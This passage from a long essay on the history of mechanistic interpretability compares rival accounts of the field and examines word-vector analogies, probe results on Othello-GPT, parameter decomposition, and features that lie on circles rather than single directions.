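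Tan is more confident about superposition, which he considers essentially correct, but he warns that the success of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. Suppose a network represents animals by leg length and tail length, and its data contain only snakes, giraffes and dogs. An autoencoder might learn one feature for each species. These features would be easy to interpret, but they would not be the two lengths that the network uses.

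Sharkey and Tan agree that the current framework leaves important things unexplained. They disagree mainly over whether it was ever good enough to deserve the name. Sharkey told a critic, Adam Shai, that he was not sure the question mattered much for what anyone should do.

### What came decades earlier

Sharkey's history depends on precursors that the progress account mentions briefly or not at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what certain networks could and could not compute. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman compressed a network's activations into a few dimensions and followed their path as the network read a sentence. Barez and colleagues also trace sparse autoencoders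 to decades of research on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who learned a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of photographs from a few active entries.

Paul Smolensky's work from around 1990 addressed how to represent which word plays which role, information that a simple sum of directions loses. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "cat" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3), whichever animal bites the other. Smolensky's tensor products multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, "dog" as subject becomes (1, 2, 0, 0) and "cat" as object becomes (0, 0, 3, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites cat" is then (1, 2, 3, 1), while "cat bites dog" is (3, 1, 1, 2). The two words occupy separate neurons here, but they need not, because the method works with any role vectors that are linearly independent.

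Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that this one formula explains why several modern methods work. They fitted tensor products to the activations of six models on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit accounted for over 90% of the variation in three models designed to summarise text as a vector, and over 60% in three language models. They then used the fitted formula to construct linear probes and sparse autoencoders that performed about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

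The sentences all had the same structure, and the researchers specified the roles themselves, so Smolensky's formula has not yet been tested on ordinary text. The formula also departs less from the linear representation hypothesis than it first appears to, because "chef as subject" and "chef as object" each still have a fixed direction. It adds a systematic relation between those directions but doesn't specify how the words' own vectors should be arranged, so it neither predicts nor rules out concepts whose vectors form a circle.

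The neuroscience precedent is less exact than Sharkey's account suggests, because neuroscientists generally explain mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to several variables, differently from how interpretability researchers explain polysemantic neurons. Sharkey calls it curious that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis, since neuroscientists had long known about mixed selectivity. He traces such observations back to perhaps 1998.

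Suppose a task has two variables, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, such as which picture an animal sees and which rule applies. Neurons that mix the two linearly might respond with a + b or 2a + b. However many such neurons there are, no weighted sum of their responses with a single cut-off can pick out the cases where exactly one variable is 1. Adding a neuron that responds only when both are 1, with response ab, makes this possible, because the weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

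*Neural population coding* explains that nonlinear mixing is useful because it gives the population's activity more dimensions, which lets other brain areas read it with simple weighted sums. Superposition, by contrast, lets a network use fewer dimensions but causes interference. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that linear mixing is only marginally present in brain recordings. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that as animals learned a task, their neurons shifted from random, nonlinear mixing to simpler, more structured selectivity. Interpretability researchers who had read this literature earlier would have been less surprised by polysemantic neurons, but they might have explained them by something other than superposition.

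The researchers accused of rediscovery acknowledged earlier work. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and cited neuroscience and compressed sensing. Their contribution was to show when small trained networks use it. People had asked how superposition related to the older concept of distributed representations, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) replied by distinguishing two ideas within that concept, composition and superposition. A network that represents colour and shape independently can compose them to represent a red triangle it has never seen, without using superposition. Applying sparse dictionaries with millions of entries to a commercial language model was also new.

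Critics think renaming old ideas still did harm. Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, agreed that reframing can be productive but argued that the AI safety community's work on superposition had produced "generational confusion and insularity".

Sharkey's estimate of the loss is much lower. When Shai asked what followed from his history, he said that knowing neuroscience and connectionism better might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability had since largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas. Another commenter, who had trained in neuroscience, questioned whether interpretability had inherited the ideas from neuroscience. The commenter argued that the shared ideas date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and that researchers in almost every science learn about a system by turning parts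 of it up or down.

Sharkey's estimate is plausible for sparse autoencoders, which several groups adopted soon after the toy models appeared, but it may be too low for geometry. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how neuroscientists first studied cells that seemed to stand for a single object, then information carried jointly by many cells, and then how that joint activity changes over time. They argue that interpretability of image recognisers followed much the same path. A researcher who knew the neuroscience history would have had reason to look for structure across whole populations from the start. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same larger subspaces.

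### Who counts as part of the field

In another history, the missing precursors are much more recent. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a community of language-processing researchers who had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. These researchers had their own workshop by 2018 and a track at their main conference by 2020. They trained probes, looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or grammar, and sometimes changed those neurons to test whether they mattered. They had also learned from mistakes, such as badly designed experiments in which probes appeared to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones.

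Olah meant his new label to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, not from these people's work. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image recogniser's output, and they had run into serious criticism. The circuits approach was new to researchers who worked on images, but when it was extended to language models in 2021, others in that area already had similar goals and methods. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. They mostly published on blogs and forums that the older community did not read.

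According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic" has since acquired four meanings. It can refer to research that identifies causes inside a network, any research on a network's insides, whatever the newer community produces, or all interpretability of AI models. To show how hard the boundary is to draw, they cite a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community. Nanda counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. He wrote that the area "feels distinct" and cited its culture and its "research taste". If taste marks the boundary, then newcomers learn that taste as part of joining, including which earlier work to read.

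Saphra and Wiegreffe include awkward results in their history, pointing out that concepts can combine nonlinearly and that sparse autoencoders still assume linearity. They also record Tim Davidson's 2024 complaint that the newer community was rediscovering manifolds "in real time".

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newer community answered that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. Earlier researchers had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while Anthropic's work on "induction heads" explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with the field's popularity and call the split a historical accident. The split can still shape what people read, but an accidental split is weaker evidence of bias than a decision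 to ignore a rival.

The gap between the two communities has also narrowed. Saphra co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, which puts both into a single history. But each broader history seems to leave someone out. A commenter complained that Sharkey had excluded research on explainable AI, where people had already found weaknesses that mechanistic methods later repeated.

Two further histories organise the past more by ideas than by communities. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts research by the part of a network that it treats as a cause, which might be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a direction or a larger subspace. It starts in 1986 with the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, because its authors inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what it had learned.

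Sorting by causes removes the impression of steady progress. A direction is often easier to interpret than a neuron, but a researcher has to train something extra to find it. Whole layers are still useful for locating a computation. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for nonlinear features, a category in this scheme that few have explored because most causal work has used linear ones.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) models the field's history on that of psychology. Behaviourists in the 1950s explained people through stimulus and response, until the cognitive revolution of the 1960s made it respectable to study mental representations. By analogy, saliency maps belong to a behaviourist period and mechanistic interpretability to a cognitive one. The analogy is useful because it separates what a model represents from what it computes with those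 representations. It is less reliable as history, because Davies and Khakzar acknowledge that the two approaches to neural networks emerged at the same time. The change was in their relative popularity.

### A rise and a fall

The most pessimistic histories describe expectations that rose and were then disappointed. In September 2026 the writer Scott Alexander summarized one for general readers. In his account, researchers first looked for one neuron per concept and found that no such mapping existed. Their "first big breakthrough" came in 2023, when they found that combinations of neurons stood for concepts and trained other networks to list the combinations. Money and excitement followed, but by 2024 and 2025 the excitement had gone. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, features that had seemed crisp turned out to be vague, and simpler methods usually did better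 at practical jobs such as detecting lies. Researchers gave up on finding a single technique and now use a collection of partial ones.

Alexander shows, as lists of findings do not, that people had expected far more from dictionaries than an interesting set of features. The vagueness he describes also fits the weaker activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Alexander's dates are harder to defend. Hinton's distributed representations and the toy models of superposition both came before 2023. The advance that year was a practical way to extract many interpretable combinations from a language model. Alexander also says that strategies that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, but the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet found abstract features that changed its behaviour. Their shortcoming was that they didn't give a complete and reliable account of the model.

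AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher and treats more than a decade of work as misdirected. But a decline in confidence does not show which assumption was wrong. Dictionaries could fall short of expectations because features are not directions, because the dictionaries are too small, or because the practical tasks never needed them. Alexander's version does not mention curved or multidimensional features, so a reader could conclude that the field had failed and still assume that concepts are directions.

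### Where the histories end

The table compares the progress account with four of its rivals. The rediscovery account it includes is the version by Hu and colleagues, which has the clearest storyline.

| History | Start | Main figures | Anomalies kept | Anomalies dropped | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, as Amodei tells it | Image recognisers, 2014–2020 | Olah and colleagues | Polysemantic neurons | Curved features | Dictionaries and circuits in Claude |
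| Waves and crises: Sharkey | 2012, with older roots | Neuroscientists and connectionists, then Olah and Elhage | Seven problems with dictionaries, including multidimensional features | Failures of saliency maps and probes | Parameter decomposition |
| Rediscovery: Hu and colleagues | Neuroscience around 1970 | Researchers who moved from single cells to populations | Selective neurons that matter little to a task; unstable dictionaries | Particular curved features | Five principles for inferring mechanisms |
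| Exclusion: Saphra and Wiegreffe | About 2016 | Language-processing researchers | Misleading probes; nonlinear combinations of concepts | Splitting and absorption of features | A united community |
| Rise and fall: Alexander | Breakthrough in 2023 | Olah and Anthropic | Vague and inconsistent features; weak practical results | Curved features | Several partial tools |

Most of these histories end near their authors' own work. Sharkey leads a team that develops parameter decomposition, and Hu and colleagues wrote the five principles. Zhang and McCoy end with the tensor products they study. Even Alexander, who has no interpretability method to promote, ends by comparing the state of the field with AI 2027, a scenario he helped write. Nearly everyone does this, so it can't count heavily against any one of them. Honest researchers can also be expected to do it, because they choose a programme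 they think addresses the most important problem and then describe the past as leading up to that problem.

There is better reason to suspect a history if the historian picked the anomalies to suit the solution. Sharkey offers a theoretical answer to every problem on his list except the mixed practical results. But other teams had reported most of those problems first, and by 2025 he was criticising a method he had helped to introduce. He also states what parameter decomposition should achieve, which experiments can check.

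The method splits a network's weights, where a sparse autoencoder splits its activations. It writes all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Training favours simple components, and it favours needing as few of them as possible for any one input. The network's output should stay almost the same when a researcher removes any combination of the unneeded components. This is stricter than requiring the output to stay almost the same when all of them are removed at once. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed.

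Shai objected that this sounded like the second wave with weights in place of activations, and rewrote part of Sharkey's essay as an argument for "Activation Decomposition" to make the point. Sharkey answered that he had never called the method a new paradigm or even a third wave, and that it resembled second-wave ideas because he had designed it to solve their problems. He had also written that existing versions were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate the method's value. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) confirmed this, calling the main method of the time impractical because it required too much computation and was too sensitive to settings.

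A year later the method had improved considerably. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The components were about as interpretable as the features from comparable activation-based methods and split less often. The method could also break up computations that several attention heads share, which other methods had struggled to do. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons. These results support Sharkey's claim that weights were a promising place to look.

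The model is tiny by current standards, though. A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, still call scaling it to large models costly and risky. Sharkey had also argued that the method could not miss any mechanisms, because its components must add up to the original weights. A commenter replied that one component might be a large remainder nobody could explain. Braun and colleagues do include remainder terms to make the sum exact, and they train these terms to be small. The guarantee therefore holds partly by construction, and the size of the remainder matters more than whether the sum is exact.

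Multidimensional features are a harder test. Sharkey expected parameter decomposition to show where each one begins and ends, and it has recovered multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. In the language model, each basic piece reads from one direction and writes to another. A further clustering step can join these pieces into larger components, but Braun and colleagues seldom used it because the pieces were usually interpretable on their own. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about multidimensional features, the anomaly that the progress account handles worst.

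Goodfire, the company where Sharkey developed the 2026 work, gives a shorter history in its summary for a wider audience. It explains that the field "has focused mainly" on activations because weights are so hard to read. The summary leaves out the waves, the neuroscience and the list of anomalies. It also omits the researchers who inspected every weight of a small network in 1986 and the team that in 2020 worked out how curve detectors function from their weights.

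## Two founding results: word analogies and Othello-GPT

Histories of the directions view often begin with word arithmetic from 2013, and its supporters often cite a 2023 experiment on a board game as a serious test that it passed. Both results hold up in part, but each depends on a choice that short retellings tend to leave out. The 2013 researchers chose which answers to allow in the word puzzles, and the 2023 researchers chose how to label the squares of the board.

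### King minus man plus woman

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig studied the word vectors that a language model had learned. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every context, whereas an activation in a modern language model changes with the context. The researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", which suggested a way to solve analogies. To find the word that is to "king" as "woman" is to "man", they calculated king − man + woman and looked for the word with the most similar vector, which in this famous example is "queen".

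Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The standard method also excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Mikolov and other colleagues mentioned this rule in a parenthesis in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, also from 2013, and it is easy to leave out when describing the method. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, although they are critical of how researchers use the hypothesis.

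An invented example with four words shows how much the rule can matter. Here king − man + woman = (5, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 1) | Allowed as an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | 0.981 | No |
| woman | (1, 1) | 0.832 | No |
| king | (5, 0) | 0.981 | No |
| queen | (5, 2.2) | 0.977 | Yes |

"King" scores slightly higher than "queen", and "man" ties with "king" because their vectors point in the same direction. "Queen" comes first only because the rule excludes the other words.

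Yet gender is a perfect direction in this example, because the step from "man" to "woman", (0, 1), and the step from "king" to "queen", (0, 2.2), differ only in length. Without the rule, the test can miss a direction that exists.

With the rule, it can also appear to find a direction that doesn't exist. Suppose that "woman" were at (1, −1), so that the step from "man" to "woman" pointed the opposite way from the step from "king" to "queen". The sum would be (5, −1). Its cosine with "queen" would be only 0.819, but "queen" would still win because it would be the only word allowed. A real vocabulary has many thousands of other candidates, but a word that is already one of the nearest to "king" still has a large advantage.

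### What the critics found and what survives

Tal Linzen made this objection in 2016, arguing that the analogy score does not distinguish consistent steps between words from words that happen to be close together. As a check, he ignored "man" and "woman" and returned the nearest neighbour of "king". This did well on some relations, such as singular and plural, because a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour. He also found that scores changed when he ran a relation backwards, although reversing a set of steps does not change how consistent they are.

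Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li went further in 2017 and argued against using such steps as a model of how words are related. They found that the method depends on the answer already being similar to the words in the question. Two methods with higher accuracy had the same weakness.

Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot showed in 2020 how the rule had distorted research on prejudice. Other researchers had presented analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as evidence of bias in word vectors. But the rule prevents the method from returning "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", so it has to return some other word, which may look like a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues accepted that word vectors contain human biases, but objected to measuring those biases with a test that couldn't return the unbiased answer.

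Analogy scores also depend on which relations are tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. BATS covers 40 kinds of relation, including verb endings, synonyms and animal sounds. A high score on a narrower test is therefore weak evidence about relations in general.

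Some relations do correspond to directions. In studies that Lee, Canby and colleagues collected, researchers found directions in the language model Llama 2 for gender, plurals, translation and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and a whole. In two other models, researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. These results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and give researchers a reason to test each relation separately.

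Later papers also partly created these analogies' place in the history. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) credits Mikolov and colleagues with introducing the linear representation hypothesis. But when Lee, Canby and colleagues searched for papers that use the term, they found only three from before 2022, and none from 2013. The earliest, from 1976, was about whether people picture numbers along an imaginary line. They found 447 papers from 2025 alone, and they trace the rise to the toy models of superposition. Mikolov's group had reported a pattern in word vectors, and the general claim about how networks store features came later. Crediting them with the hypothesis is a mild version of what chemistry textbooks did when they traced the modern concept of an element to Boyle.

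A researcher who studies only word vectors also can't change one halfway through a computation and see whether the output changes as predicted, because the vectors are a fixed table of numbers. Researchers could run this test on Othello-GPT.

### A language model that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues asked whether language models only memorise patterns in their data or also represent the situation that produced those patterns. They chose the board game Othello because they could always work out the true state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them requires tracking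 the flips.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares the players chose, with no board and no rules, and the model had to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

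They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network, so training had made little difference. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probes cut the error rate to as low as 1.7%. A flexible probe can compute a property that the network doesn't represent, but the nonlinear probes were wrong more than 25% of the time on the untrained network, so they evidently relied on something Othello-GPT had learned.

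To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They picked a square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different state, then repeated this in each later layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them, both judged against the altered board. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

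Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was a serious anomaly for the directions view, because the model clearly used the board state but linear probes could not recover it.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda was suspicious of the result because he expected networks to store features as directions. In Nanda's account, Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear. The clue was a single neuron that, on odd-numbered moves, responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same squares with the colours swapped.

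Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each. It can therefore treat each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, without tracking its colour. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" and trained new linear probes on the same network.

Arithmetic shows why this could matter. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m × t gives the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white.

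| Player to move | Owner of the disc | m | t | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

Suppose the activation stores m and t along separate directions. A disc is white when exactly one of m and t is 1. As in the earlier example of mixed selectivity, no weighted sum with a single cut-off can pick out those cases. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product of m and t, so it would succeed even though the network stores both linearly.

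The original error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear probes were right 77% to 80% of the time.

With the new labels, the best linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for linear probes and 98.7% for nonlinear probes using the black and white labels. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves on 1,000 test cases.

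| Change to the board | No edit | Edit using the nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The network therefore sorts moves by player, which fits the labels "mine" and "yours". This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the probes.

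The nonlinear method flipped discs almost as well as the linear one, so a successful edit shows that the network uses the information, but not how it stores it. The linear result is more informative because its method is more restricted. The nonlinear method can calculate a different change for every position, while Nanda and colleagues added the same direction each time. This would probably fail if the change needed to flip a disc depended on the rest of the board.

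### Did the hypothesis survive falsification?

In the 2024 reading list *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda describes the first Othello paper as a serious attempt to falsify the linear representation hypothesis and writes that the hypothesis "survived falsification". Whether it did depends on which claim the paper could have falsified.

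The claim that Othello-GPT stores black and white as directions did not hold up. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this more clearly by comparing probes with a simple baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips. The baseline is right about 80% of the time, while the linear probe for black and white is right 74% of the time. The probe therefore provides no evidence that the network computes the effect of flips.

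The surviving claim is that Othello-GPT represents the board with some set of features that are directions. This is much harder to refute, because a researcher who fails with one set of labels can try another. If the network had stored colour and turn as directions instead, "mine" would have been the product of the two, and a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would have failed. Researchers would then have found the linear representation by switching the labels to "black" and "white". Either outcome would have supported the hypothesis, as long as they tried both sets of labels.

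A researcher could choose any direction, pick a cut-off and label each input by which side of the cut-off its activation falls on. A linear probe for this label would succeed by construction, even if the label were meaningless. The hypothesis therefore has content only if something restricts which labels count as features.

Nanda and colleagues recognised the difficulty and illustrated it with gravity. Newton's law uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that calculates gravitational force has a neuron whose value is this squared distance, researchers could call it either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Nanda and colleagues concluded that what makes a feature natural "may be in the eye of the beholder".

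Still, the new labels were better than an excuse. They applied one simple change to every square, and the symmetry of the game gave a reason for it. Changing labels does not guarantee success either, since "black" and "white" are themselves a relabelling of "mine" and "yours", and linear probes fail on them. Nor did the change make the task much easier. Garg found that the baseline without flips scores 81% on the new labels, almost the same as on the old ones, while the linear probe reaches 99%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves:

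share = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

For "mine" and "yours" the share is 92%. For black and white it is −30%.

The relabelling also led to new findings, including the attention heads and the successful removal of discs, which Li and colleagues had not attempted. Olah's prediction also gives the hypothesis some support, although the version Nanda reported did not specify which linear features the network would use. Nobody had decided beforehand which labels would be acceptable, or how many failed attempts would refute the hypothesis. A stricter test would set both before anyone trained a probe.

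So the experiment is strong evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis in this network, but little evidence for the strong form, because finding one set of linear features can't show that all features are linear. "Survived falsification" fairly describes what happened to an apparent counterexample, but it suggests a stricter test than the one that took place.

The episode also shows how an established view can improve research taste. Because Nanda expected features to be directions, he found a published result puzzling and had an idea of where to look for the answer, much as Kuhn thought firm expectations help scientists notice when something is wrong. The risk is that researchers will treat the next nonlinear result the same way. If they assume the right labels must exist, they may keep searching for them when the better explanation is that the feature is not a direction.

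### How Othello models use the board

Later studies mostly confirm that models trained on Othello represent the board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that this representation affects the predicted move at certain layers, and that the model apparently develops and uses it about halfway through the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

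*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board that the usual probes miss. The researchers removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 33%, no better than choosing at random among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at the layer they tested, but a linear probe could not have found a nonlinear one.

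Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the model and tested the limits of the linear edits. In some cases, adding a direction at just one layer produced nearly perfect predictions for the altered board. Even when Baldwin replaced the whole activation with one constructed from the board of a different game, the model still largely separated legal from illegal moves. This worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6, so the layer where a feature is easiest to read need not be the best place to change it.

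Baldwin also found that a linear probe could identify whose turn it was more than 99% of the time. This supports the explanation of the original failure, because both parts of the product m × t are then available as directions. Changing the turn in an early layer made the model rebuild much of the board with the colours swapped, but with mistakes.

Other edits had side effects. In one position, flipping the corner disc also flipped a neighbouring disc in the model's representation, because the probe's directions for the two squares were not at right angles. Baldwin could not tell whether the model had mixed the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

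The clearest limit came from a feature Baldwin added to the game, where a probe's high accuracy made its directions look more useful than they were. In a new set of training games, each player favoured one of the four corners. A linear probe identified the preferred corner 99% of the time, but steering along its directions worked only partly. Steering could change the model's top move, but the old preference never disappeared, and stronger edits made the predictions incoherent. A probe for the same property reached 93% even on a model that had never seen biased players, because discs tend to gather in the preferred corner.

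The board explains only part of the model's play. If Othello-GPT always computed its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and that this became more common towards the end. By then most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network has more than one way to find a move. Later work suggests that it calculates the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, although a more compact method could exist alongside them.

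The directions also show signs of structure. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and nothing in the probe requires them to be related. Yet *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for neighbouring squares are close together, and that projecting the directions onto two dimensions roughly reproduces the board's grid. Li and colleagues had already noticed a similar pattern in their own probes and suggested it for future study.

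Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied this structure using Smolensky's tensor products. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also converts the activation into a grid of numbers B and scores every combination of square and state with the same formula:

score = rᵀBf

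With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe was 99% accurate with only 58% as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. The linear probes' accuracy fell to 85% when they were compressed to the same size without this structure. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. Edits based on the new probe also changed the predicted moves almost perfectly.

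Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg could recover the original linear directions from the new probe, so the 192 directions may be projections of something more organised. If so, the earlier result would still hold, but a list of separate directions would leave out how the squares are related. They do not claim that Othello-GPT stores the board as a tensor product. Researchers have to specify the squares and states in advance, so the new probe depends on their choice of features as much as the linear probes did.

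## Features that are not single directions

Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis until researchers labelled the board differently and found that the representation was linear. Since 2024, several teams have reported other apparent exceptions, including days of the week represented on a circle, numbers on a helix, and lists of symbols that a network distinguishes only by the magnitude of their representations. Some of these findings conflict with the hypothesis more than others.

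### Three kinds of exception

- A multidimensional linear feature occupies a plane or a larger flat space. One weighted sum cannot recover it, but two or more can.
- A curved feature has values that follow a bent line or surface. Weighted sums may still read it, but a straight step from one value to another passes through points that match no value.
- A truly nonlinear feature has no directions of its own, so weighted sums cannot separate it from other features.

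A feature can be both multidimensional and curved. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle within a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call their circles linear because they lie in a flat space, and nonlinear only because that space has more than one dimension. They added this explanation after an earlier version of the paper started a debate about the difference, which Olah joined.

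### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features that someone has plotted on the same graph. Suppose a feature gives two numbers for each input. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes produces a pair of numbers, a and b, that meets either of these conditions:

1. a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
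2. a and b are never active together. Breeds of dog would meet this condition if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation of the axes. To illustrate why a circle qualifies, the table places the seven days of an idealised week on a circle of radius one, at multiples of 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
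|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (Tuesday) | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| 2 (Wednesday) | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| 3 (Thursday) | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| 4 (Friday) | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| 5 (Saturday) | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| 6 (Sunday) | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

The first coordinate, the reading along one direction, is 0.623 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The two coordinates are not independent, because a first coordinate of 0.623 leaves only two possible values for the second. The other condition requires many of the points to lie on one straight line, but no line passes through more than two.

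A tilted direction could give every day a different reading. At 10 degrees to the first axis, Monday reads 0.985, Tuesday 0.750 and Wednesday −0.050. But moving on by one day then lowers the reading by 0.235 from Monday, lowers it by 0.800 from Tuesday and raises it by 0.867 from Saturday. In the plane, moving on by one day is always the same rotation. To add n days to a day at (x, y), rotate it by θ = n × 51.4°:

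new x = x cos θ − y sin θ

new y = x sin θ + y cos θ

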